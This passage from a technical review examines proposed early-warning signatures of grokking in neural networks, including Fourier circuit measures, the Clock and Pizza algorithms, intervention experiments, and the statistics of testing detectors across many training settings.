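| Above 10 times, for two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Above 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

Under the chosen rule, the median lead time was 1,068 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 142 to 2,426. Only 4 of the 10 alarms were correct. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the detection rate and the lead time, as Xu did for SCAN and Dyck, the detector would have looked far more useful.

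With another group of previously used seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the networks that grokked. The threshold therefore didn't carry over reliably even within the range of settings where it was developed. The alarm still worked on modular multiplication, with a shorter lead time, but it failed in some other conditions, such as training on half of the addition table.

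Wang and colleagues also compared the residual with the weight norm. When they scored each run by its highest value, the chance that a grokking run scored above a non-grokking one was 98% for the norm and 41% for the residual, although a different way of scoring the residual had given 93%. The runs covered several values of weight decay, so the norm may only have reflected the weight decay. In runs at a single weight decay, small random changes to the weights had about three times as much effect in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. The norm did not show this pattern. They therefore present the residual as a way to find unstable periods in these networks, and explicitly not as a universal predictor.

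### Separating the representation from the readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues used a set of measures that can be applied to any network ending in a linear layer. They called that layer the readout and everything before it the encoder, which turns an input into a list of activations, the representation. They studied modular addition, permutation composition, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on 3 of 40 binary inputs. They trained MLPs and transformers with three seeds each.

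To compute their main measure, the critical dimension, they group the network's activations by answer. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which one can project the groups and still have an even chance of separating them with linear boundaries, so a low value means the groups are easy to separate. In every combination of task and architecture, it began to fall before held-out accuracy began to rise. This early part made up about 20–80% of the total fall on training examples and 5–50% on held-out ones. They conclude that the representation improves gradually from early on. This contradicts a strict version of Kumar and colleagues' account, in which feature learning starts only when the network groks, but fits a version in which it starts slowly.

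The second measure compares how well the readout's learning signal matches the answers on training examples and on held-out examples. The difference was typically largest between the end of memorization and the start of grokking, and much smaller in the comparison networks that generalized without delay or otherwise did not grok.

The two architectures improved their representations differently. As the critical dimension fell, the centres of the groups became more aligned in MLPs and less aligned in transformers. The directions in which the groups spread out changed in the opposite way. A detector based on either kind of alignment would need opposite thresholds for the two architectures, while one based on the critical dimension could use the same direction of change for both. (The paper contradicts itself about which changes in alignment make the groups easier to separate, so the explanation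 is less certain than the measured difference.)

Chou and colleagues also examined the *Omnigrok* experiment on handwritten digits, which enlarges the starting weights and trains on 1,000 images. The critical dimension rose before the network generalized, and a new readout trained on the same representation became less accurate. They call this grokking spurious because the representation first got worse and the delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data. A network can therefore have a typical grokking curve without the gradual improvement seen in the algorithmic tasks. Prakash and Martin's digit network used a similar recipe, so the signatures found in it may not apply to grokking in arithmetic.

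### Routing in a language model

The detectors so far apply to small networks that see the same examples many times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studies OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that sees most of its training text only once. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of input to only a few of them. An input's pathway is the sequence of experts it passes through.

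One measure counts the changes needed to turn one input's pathway through the experts into another's, and a second measures how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next. After the loss on a group of training examples had levelled off, pathways became more alike across inputs, and the experts chosen in consecutive layers became more similar. Both measures correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests that developers could monitor generalization without running the benchmarks.

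The evidence comes from ten checkpoints of one model. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over ten checkpoints, whether or not one depends on the other. The delayed jumps also come partly from the analysis. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so accuracy within each group has to rise around that step. They then matched these groups to training examples by similarity of meaning, and the length of the delay depends on the match.

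Most language models similar to those in small grokking studies are dense, meaning every input passes through the whole network. These models have no pathways, so the detector can't produce an alarm or a missed detection in them. To extend the detector to dense models, researchers would first have to decide what corresponds to a pathway, then test the new measure separately.

### What timing can show

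Two detectors can fire at about the same step without detecting the same event. Across several learning rates, their timing will agree to some extent because slower training delays almost everything. A better comparison uses different seeds within one setting and checks whether the runs where one detector fires late are also the runs where the other does.

Xu's data contain an example where this fails. Xu multiplied a transformer's query and key attention matrices in both orders and measured how far the two products differ. (The commutator defect instead compares two orders of training.) The difference peaked temporarily before or at grokking in all six runs in the table of definitions, which Xu counts as 100% reliability. But the peak came at step 600 in all three Dyck runs, which first reached 95% accuracy at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400, and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, which reached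 it between steps 2,500 and 4,000. The peak's timing therefore gave no indication of which seed would grok first. Xu also describes the commutator alarm as coming before this peak, but in one SCAN run the alarm came 200 steps after it.

Disagreement between tasks is more informative when the order of two events changes. In Xu's modular addition example, the largest singular value of the query matrix separated from the second about 300 steps before grokking. On SCAN and Dyck, the separation came mostly after grokking, and Xu now treats it there as a consequence of continued weight decay. An event that follows grokking on one task can't be a general requirement for it. The same reasoning applies to the rank compression that Truong found continuing long after networks had grokked.

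A difference in order can also come from the measurements. Xu computed the commutator defect every 100 steps in these runs but saved weights only every 200 to 500 steps, so gaps of a few hundred steps may not be real. The step at which grokking is said to happen can also shift by thousands of steps depending on the definition used. Detectors can also disagree because they measure different parts of the same process. Chou and colleagues' critical dimension falls gradually from early in training, while Tang and colleagues' loop appears around the grokking step. Both results could be correct, since a representation can become easier to separate well before its points form a clear circle.

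## Evidence from reverse-engineered circuits and from interventions

The timing of two alarms can't show whether they come from the same process. Researchers who have worked out what a trained network computes can look for the mechanism itself instead of relying on a detector. They can also alter the mechanism or the signature and see what else changes. Most of this work has been on modular addition.

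### A worked example of addition on a circle

Suppose a network adds 3 and 5 modulo 7, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, it places the number $a$ at an angle of $a \times 360^\circ/7$, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, and 51.4° is the angle for 1. The network works with sines and cosines, so it adds the angles through the identity from the first section:

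$$\cos(154.3^\circ+257.1^\circ) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62 = \cos 51.4^\circ.$$

It then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
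| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers with one frequency, and 1.60 higher with two. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015, which helps explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered uses five frequencies.

They confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. A formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 hidden units. Replacing those units' activations with the formula raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

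### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these checks into two measures for any saved step of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores contain only the waves at the key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those waves removed from the scores. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little harm to a network that has only memorized. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network starts to depend on the circuit.

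In the main run, excluded loss and training loss fell together for the first 1,400 epochs, while the network memorized. The circuit was forming from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, when excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. The two measures thus tracked a change that began about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell.

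This is stronger evidence than an early warning from a generic statistic such as effective rank, because each measure tests whether a specific computation contributes to the network's answers. A researcher can therefore use each one to decide which of the table's four combinations a run fits.

### Why these measures are tied to the task

Computing either measure requires knowing the key frequencies, which differ from network to network. Nanda and colleagues identified them from the finished network, so they could trace the circuit's development only after training, too late to give a warning. They also state that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

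The measures also assume that the network uses only a few frequencies, but Mehendale and Chopra's MLP used nearly all of those available. If a researcher kept the waves in $a+b$ at every frequency, restricted loss would be the loss after averaging the network's scores over all pairs with the same sum. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, roughly 30% of those pairs would be training pairs. A network that had only memorized would answer the training pairs correctly, so the average would tend to favour the right answer, and a low restricted loss would not be evidence of a circuit.

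A task without a circular structure would have no frequencies to keep or remove, so a researcher would have to reverse-engineer the network's solution and then build new measures from it.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Even for modular addition, networks don't all compute the answer in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so amounts to an MLP. Both models placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

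Model B implements the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network must multiply the two inputs' coordinates, which attention makes possible. Model A implements what they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and computes the answer from the midpoint's direction. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 points towards 3, and 2 + 4 is 6. 9 + 9 is also 6 (modulo 12), but the midpoint points towards 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network must treat opposite directions alike. This requires an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily produce.

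The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other on the clock face, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. They have different sums, but the midpoint can't tell them apart. The scores show this as an extra factor:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

A network can compensate by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embedding to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for Model B.

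Two detectors are based on these differences. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects a score in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. It should be high for a Pizza, which averages the two embeddings, and it was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B. Distance irrelevance takes the score a network gives the right answer and divides its typical spread among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by its spread over all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza, whose extra factor depends only on $a-b$, and it was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B.

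Both detectors are better at recognizing a Pizza than a Clock. An ideal Clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair, so both spreads are zero and distance irrelevance is undefined. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 must therefore come from its departures from the ideal. A high value shows only that the Pizza's pattern is absent, which doesn't establish that a Clock is present. The formula for an ideal Clock's scores also implies an average gradient symmetricity of zero, well below Model B's 33%. The cut-off for distance irrelevance is uncertain too, because Zhong and colleagues describe values from 0.4 to 1 as typical of a Clock but use 0.6 as the boundary in their plots.

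"The Clock and the Pizza" describes an experiment on what determines the algorithm, in which many networks were trained with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza and networks with more of it learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch to the Clock. Changing one factor in training can therefore change the mechanism while accuracy stays at 100%, so a detector that stops finding the original mechanism after such a change may be correct.

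### How finely to distinguish mechanisms

Whether Models A and B share a mechanism depends on the level of description. The verdict on a signature changes with it:

| Definition of the mechanism | Networks that have it | Circle in the embedding | Score that depends on $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on circles | A and B | Present in both, so general over the pair | Absent in B, so a missed detection |
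| Pizza | A only | Also present in B, so a false alarm | Present only in A, as it should be |
| Clock | B only | Also present in A, so a false alarm | Present only in A, so wrong both times |

The measurements are identical in every row, which is why Trott asks researchers to specify what counts as the same mechanism.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether different networks learn the same algorithm, extending the question from modular addition to groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. They describe an algorithm that works for any finite group. It represents each element by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. They found that networks of different architectures consistently learned this algorithm, but which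 matrices a given network used, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. They call this mixed evidence for universality.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this arbitrariness in two-layer networks to competition between frequencies within each hidden unit, where the winner depends on the starting weights. A detector that looked for one particular frequency would then fail from one seed to the next, even within a single setting.

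McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. That works because 15 is 3 times 5. The modulus 59 is prime and has no such factors, but a wave at frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so a unit with that frequency that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. Each frequency narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and several sets together single out one number. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both a Pizza transformer and a Clock transformer.

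*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the MLP layer outputs in the Pizza algorithm by trying every input, and it examines how the layer computes that output. Two networks could both implement the Pizza algorithm and still differ in how their MLP layers do this.

These descriptions are compatible but support different predictions, so the right level of description depends on what the detector is for. The abstract algorithm covers more networks, so a signature of it could apply more widely. But only Zhong and colleagues' finer distinction indicates which pairs a network will get wrong if it loses some of its circles. With one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of $a-b$, while Model B's did not depend on $a-b$.

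### Generalization without the expected circuit

Many networks solve modular addition without either algorithm in a recognizable form. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the networks without circular embeddings arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

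These percentages probably overstate how often networks avoid periodic computation. To count as circular, a network's four main directions of variation had to match single waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. An embedding that used many frequencies with equal strength could fail this test because its main directions could be mixtures of waves. The experiments also deliberately varied attention, so 34% isn't an estimate for ordinary transformers. The percentages concern only accuracy, not whether networks reached it late in training.

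The delay can also occur without the circuit, as in Miller and colleagues' models without hidden units, and the circuit can form long before the delay ends, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A study that scores a circuit detector against the grokking step will therefore count some alarms as errors even though the circuit has formed, and accept others even though the model has no such circuit.

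### What an intervention can show

So far, the evidence about signatures comes mostly from watching them. An intervention changes something during training or in the trained network and compares the result with an unchanged copy. What it can show depends on what the researcher changes:

| What the researcher changes | What they watch | If it responds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | The signature | The signature depends on the mechanism in this setting | The detector does not track the mechanism in this setting |
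| The signature | The outcome, such as the grokking step | The signature, or something that changed with it, affects the outcome | The signature is not a cause here, but may still be a sign of one |
| A factor that affects both, such as weight decay | The outcome | The factor affects the outcome by some route | The factor makes little difference here |

A detector needs a signature that follows the mechanism, but the signature doesn't have to cause anything. A barometer is useful even though moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. When Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank and Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction, neither change made grokking come earlier. These results are evidence against the signatures causing grokking, but they don't show whether the signatures follow a mechanism. Testing that requires changing the mechanism.

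All three interpretations assume that the intervention changed only its target. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani) adds a penalty that pushes the embedding and the output layer towards a few frequencies. Networks trained up to three times faster and skipped the grokking delay. This suggests that sparse periodic structure helps, but such a penalty also shrinks the weights. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen patterns instead of waves would show how much of the gain comes from the periodic structure.

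### Forks in weight decay

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, a single-author preprint, proposed a detector for Fourier circuits that doesn't require the key frequencies in advance. At each saved step, Sivasankar averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the unit's strongest frequency. If $m$ is the share of units that have the most common frequency and $c$ is the share expected by chance, then the frequency synchronization degree is

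$$\text{FSD} = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}.$$

The alarm was triggered at 0.80, when roughly four in five units had the same strongest frequency. In nine runs of two-layer transformers trained on modular addition, this happened 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking.

This measure also assumes that the circuit takes one form. If a layer divided its units evenly among five frequencies, as a network like the one Nanda and colleagues studied might, FSD would stay below 0.2 and never trigger the alarm.

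To show that the circuit was complete long before grokking, Sivasankar saved one network at step 1,000 and continued training six copies with different values of weight decay:

| Weight decay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the fork to grokking | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Did not grok |

For the first three copies, the delay was exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit already worked at step 1,000 and that the network only had to lose what it had memorized.

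The forks can't support this conclusion, because they changed weight decay, not synchronization. They belong in the last row of the table of interventions. Notsawo and colleagues derived the same inverse relationship without assuming any circuit. Weight decay may also affect the circuit directly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for any Fourier structure to form.

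The preprint's measurements suggest that the circuit was still changing at the fork. At step 1,000, it took four frequencies to account for 90% of a typical unit's variation with the answer. In the unchanged copy, this number fell to one only at step 2,500, which Sivasankar treats as the end of circuit formation. The copy with a weight decay of 3 had grokked by step 2,000, so stronger weight decay may have made the circuit form sooner. The exact fit is also limited evidence, since it uses three copies of one network measured every 500 steps. The relationship held closely in forks with a modulus of 131 but only loosely in those with a modulus of 53.

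Sivasankar also changed the architecture, with one run each:

| Architecture | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, standard | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Two layers, attention only | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| One layer, standard | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| Two layers, MLP only | 500 | Never |

The alarm came after grokking in the one-layer network, so Sivasankar described early synchronization as a property of networks with several layers, but one run isn't enough to establish that. The first row is also unreliable, because another table in the preprint lists the alarm for the same run at step 1,500.

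The MLP-only network serves as a negative control, and the detector gave a false alarm on it. The network predicts from the last position, which holds a separator, and only attention moves information between positions. As the preprint describes it, the network therefore had no access to the numbers it was supposed to add, and any pattern in the activations behind the alarm would be rounding error. For the same reason, the network's failure is not evidence about the Fourier algorithm, though Sivasankar took it as evidence that the algorithm needs attention.

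In a later version of the preprint, retitled *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim because the forks never manipulated synchronization. The new version doesn't rely on the forks, the architecture comparisons or the addition results. It also replaces the original significance test, which shuffled the strongest frequencies among the units. Shuffling leaves the number of units with each frequency unchanged, so it could not change the score. The new test compares trained networks with 200 untrained ones for each task. The new version adds that the signal comes after memorization and predicts the grokking step poorly.

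A correction to the analysis of modular multiplication bears on whether the early signal generalizes across tasks. In the first version, the alarm for multiplication came 10,000 steps after grokking, and Sivasankar took the early signal to be specific to addition. But the analysis had averaged activations over inputs with the same sum rather than the same product. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7, for instance, $3^2$ is 2 and $3^3$ is 6, so 2 × 6 is $3^{2+3}$, or 5.

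Sivasankar therefore averaged activations by the correct answer and searched for waves with the numbers arranged in three different orders. With a modulus of 97, the signal rose first in the discrete-log order in 17 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the threshold and comparison order. Each comparison used the same networks, so the measurement caused the late signal in the usual order. The signature's range seemed limited partly because of an error in how the detector searched for it.

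On $S_5$, the group of all rearrangements of five objects, the signal usually appeared earlier when Sivasankar measured it with that group's own representations, but on another group, $D_{16}$, there was no consistent difference.

To test directly whether synchronization helps cause grokking, researchers could make two copies of a network partway through training and keep the original weight decay in both. They would disrupt the agreement among units in one copy and make an equally large change to the other that left the agreement intact. If only the first copy took longer to grok, there would be stronger evidence that synchronization is a cause.

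### Adding structure to the representation

Howe (2026) came closer to manipulating the mechanism in the single-author preprint *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that favored similar final representations for inputs in the same group and different ones for inputs in different groups. Howe changed only the grouping, which was based on the value of $a+b$, the value of $a-b$, or a randomly assigned label.

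| Added grouping | Runs that grokked | Median grokking epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| $a+b$, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 |
| $a+b$, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 |
| $a+b$, strength 1.0 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 |
| $a-b$, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random, all strengths | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 |
| None, with the weight norm copied from $a+b$ runs | 0 of 15 | Over 50,000 |

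The contrast between the random grouping and the other two is large and well controlled, because the form of the loss and the sizes of the groups were the same. Grouping by $a-b$ is wrong for addition, but a network can compute $a-b$ from the same sines and cosines it needs for $a+b$. It can satisfy the random grouping only by memorizing. Howe concludes that generalization depends on whether the added structure is compatible with the features the circuit uses. The preprint adds that in a companion study, where the groups were bands of magnitude, only 1 of 15 runs generalized. (Its limitations section describes the same experiment as still to be done.)

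Howe concludes more broadly that the grokking delay is the time a network takes to form the right structure. If so, supplying that structure should shorten the delay, but the evidence for this is much weaker. At two of the three strengths, the typical network with the correct grouping took longer than the same seed without it. At the highest strength, 6 of 10 runs were faster, and the best took 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500. But two of the ten did not grok within the limit, while every network without a grouping did. The claim that only the correct grouping speeds up grokking is also too strong, because one run grouped by $a-b$ took 64% as long as its baseline.

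The random grouping shows that incompatible structure can block generalization, but not that a lack of structure causes the delay in ordinary training. The same representation has to serve both the task and the random groups, an obstacle that doesn't exist in ordinary training. At the highest strength, the network also took 10,000 to 15,000 epochs just to fit the training data.

The extra term doubled or tripled the weight norm. The control runs, which copied that norm, show that a larger norm alone did not cause generalization. Howe later obtained a median speed-up of 8.6 times by clamping the norm, but every clamped run also had the correct grouping, so it is unknown how much the clamping and the grouping each contributed.

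Howe also tracked two signatures, the concentration of the embedding in a few frequencies and the clustering of held-out inputs by answer, and reports that structure came before generalization in all 95 runs. However, 44 of those runs never generalized, so they meet this criterion automatically. The other 51 met it if either signature crossed a low threshold at any epoch before generalization. A stricter result is that no network put more than 80% of its embedding's periodic strength into eight frequencies without generalizing. This supports the specificity of the frequency signature for this task and architecture, including under the random grouping.

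### Why necessity in one setting does not give generality

Removing a component can show that a network needs it. The first version of Sivasankar's paper reports that a grokked two-layer transformer fell from 99.8% to 5.4% accuracy without its second-layer attention. But many of Manir and Rupa's MLPs, which have no attention, also grokked. The transformer needed attention because it had learned a solution that used attention. A network with another architecture can learn a different solution, and the removal experiment doesn't show whether it will.

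Once trained, the same transformer kept 88% accuracy without its first MLP layer, where Sivasankar had measured synchronization. This weakens the case that the layer causes the network's answers, but a detector could still use the synchronization.

Interventions that prevent something during training also give results specific to the setup tested. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the network does not grok when the embedding stays fixed at its random starting values, so learning the embedding was necessary in that setup. In principle, a later layer could learn the periodic pattern from a fixed embedding if the embedding gave every number a sufficiently distinct vector. A wider network or different training might make that possible. Researchers have already found such an exception for weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without regularization, but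 Kumar and colleagues' MLP did.

To extend a result about necessity, researchers have to repeat the intervention in each new setting. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes such a test for networks that use different learning rules. The test removes the input frequencies that are strongest in the first layer and measures how far accuracy falls. It compares this with removing the same number of random frequencies, drawn 20 times for each network. If the strongest frequencies matter much more than random ones under every rule, the networks all depend on a few frequencies. The networks could still combine their frequencies differently, since both a Clock and a Pizza would fail without their circles. The test therefore also needs to check, for example, whether the scores depend only on $a+b-c$ or also on $a-b$.

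## Evidence from many settings at once: statistics and a test plan

When a researcher combines test results from several settings, the number of settings matters more than the number of training runs, because a claim that a detector is general is a claim about settings. Counting 30 networks from those settings as 30 observations would overstate the evidence.

### Seeds are not settings

Under the square activation, Xu's $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ alarm went off in 15 of 15 seeds. If the true detection rate were $p$, the chance of 15 detections in a row would be $p^{15}$, which falls below 2.5% when $p$ is below 0.78. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate therefore runs from 78% to 100%. That interval applies only to further seeds in the same setting and not to ReLU, where the alarm went off in 0 of 15.

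For a claim about settings, the sample size in the same calculation has to be the number of settings. Suppose a detector has worked in three settings drawn at random from the range of interest. If it works in a share $q$ of that range, the chance of three successes is $q^3$, which is below 5% when $q$ is below 0.37. At 95% confidence, the detector could therefore still fail in up to 63% of settings. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided method used for the seeds would give 71%.) Lowering the one-sided limit to 10% takes 29 settings without a failure, and lowering it to 5% takes 59.

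Even these figures are optimistic, because researchers rarely choose settings at random. They usually start from a setting that works and change whatever is easy to change. For example, Xu tested the commutator defect on three tasks, but always in transformers, so those results give no bound on the failure rate among MLPs.

Pooling the runs makes the problem worse. The $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ alarm detected 15 of 30 networks across the two activation functions, or 50%, with a usual 95% interval of 31% to 69%. The detection rate for each activation function falls outside that interval. With 45 square runs and 15 ReLU runs, the pooled rate would have been 75%, so it depends on how many networks of each kind the researcher trained.

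A standard formula shows why extra seeds don't help. If a researcher draws $k$ settings at random and trains $m$ seeds in each, the variance of the average detection rate is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{w}{km},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true rate between settings and $w$ is the average variance from seed to seed within a setting. More seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose the detector always works in half of all settings and never in the other half. Then $w$ is zero and $v$ is 0.25, and two settings give a standard error of 0.35 with any number of seeds. Treating 30 runs as independent would give 0.09.

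### Generalization measures as a precedent

Researchers who study image networks faced this problem on a much larger scale. They had dozens of generalization measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and expected to be higher when the network's generalization gap (test error minus training error) is larger. A generalization measure is much like a detector, except that researchers can easily check the quantity it is supposed to track.

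Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (the rate at which training switches off random units), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They trained every combination on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped each run at about the same training loss because differences in that loss could themselves have predicted the generalization gap.

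They scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked incorrectly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1 and random guessing about 0. However, pooling all the networks can inflate a measure's score. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth alone and guesses between networks of equal depth. It would score 0.362 in their pool, because depth had a large effect on the gap and two-thirds of pairs differed in depth.

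They therefore also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. They averaged these correlations for each hyperparameter, then took the mean of the seven averages, which they called $\Psi$. The depth-only measure can rank networks along only one of the seven hyperparameters, so its $\Psi$ can't be much above 1/7. The table compares the depth-only measure with four real measures.

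| Measure | Pooled $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 0.362 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) | 0.934 (depth) |
| Sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 (dropout) | 0.816 (depth) |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) | 0.824 (depth) |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 (depth) | −0.073 (weight decay) |

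The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Its pooled score is almost the same as the depth-only measure's, but its $\Psi$ is nearly three times as high. The spectral bound multiplies together each layer's largest singular value. It comes from a theorem that limits the generalization gap, yet it ranked networks the wrong way round along all seven hyperparameters.

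Changing one hyperparameter at a time doesn't show that a measure explains the gap, since the hyperparameter could affect both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated how much information a measure's ranking of two networks gives about the ranking of their gaps once one or two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted sharpness measure scored 0.054 for the least favourable choice of hyperparameters. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of five percentage points added scored 0.050. The sharpness measure therefore gave some information beyond the hyperparameters, but not much.

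### The worst case instead of the average

$\Psi$ is still an average, so it can hide failures in particular settings. Ordinary sharpness has a respectable $\Psi$ of 0.398, yet it tended to rank networks the wrong way round when only dropout changed. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory of generalization is only as strong as its weakest prediction, and proposed scoring measures by their worst result.

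They call a pair of settings that differ only in one hyperparameter, such as two layers versus three, an environment. They trained ten seeds in each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of those pairs that a measure ranks incorrectly, with more weight on pairs that have a larger difference in the gap. A coin flip would score 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. Seeds vary within an environment and settings vary between environments, whereas pooled scores mix the two kinds of variation.

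The study tested 24 measures on two image datasets, using about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure ranked all the pairs incorrectly in at least one environment. Many other environments couldn't test the measures because the differences in the gap were no larger than the noise. Changing the width, for example, barely affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 width environments were usable. Including the rest would have added many results determined by chance.

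If every measure fails somewhere, the worst score alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. Dziugaite and colleagues used the worst scores to find where each measure fails. For instance, a measure based on flatness and weight size predicted the effect of adding a fourth layer to a three-layer network, but failed completely when a fifth was added. Almost all such failures came from CIFAR-10, on which their smaller networks overfitted badly. An average over both datasets would have hidden this pattern.

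The two studies also disagree about depth. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that tracked its effect well on CIFAR-10. On the same dataset, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than a coin flip for depth on average. They point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not. So even with thousands of networks, a conclusion about depth held only for the population of settings that the researchers had sampled.

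More recently, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with harder test data, using altered versions of the CIFAR-10 images. Many measures had an average sign-error close to or above 0.5 when only the learning rate changed, though a broad set did better when only weight decay changed. A measure picked for its overall correlation could therefore be useless for choosing a learning rate.

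### Sharpness and the scale of the weights

Sharpness, which did best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. One common version is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make this number arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

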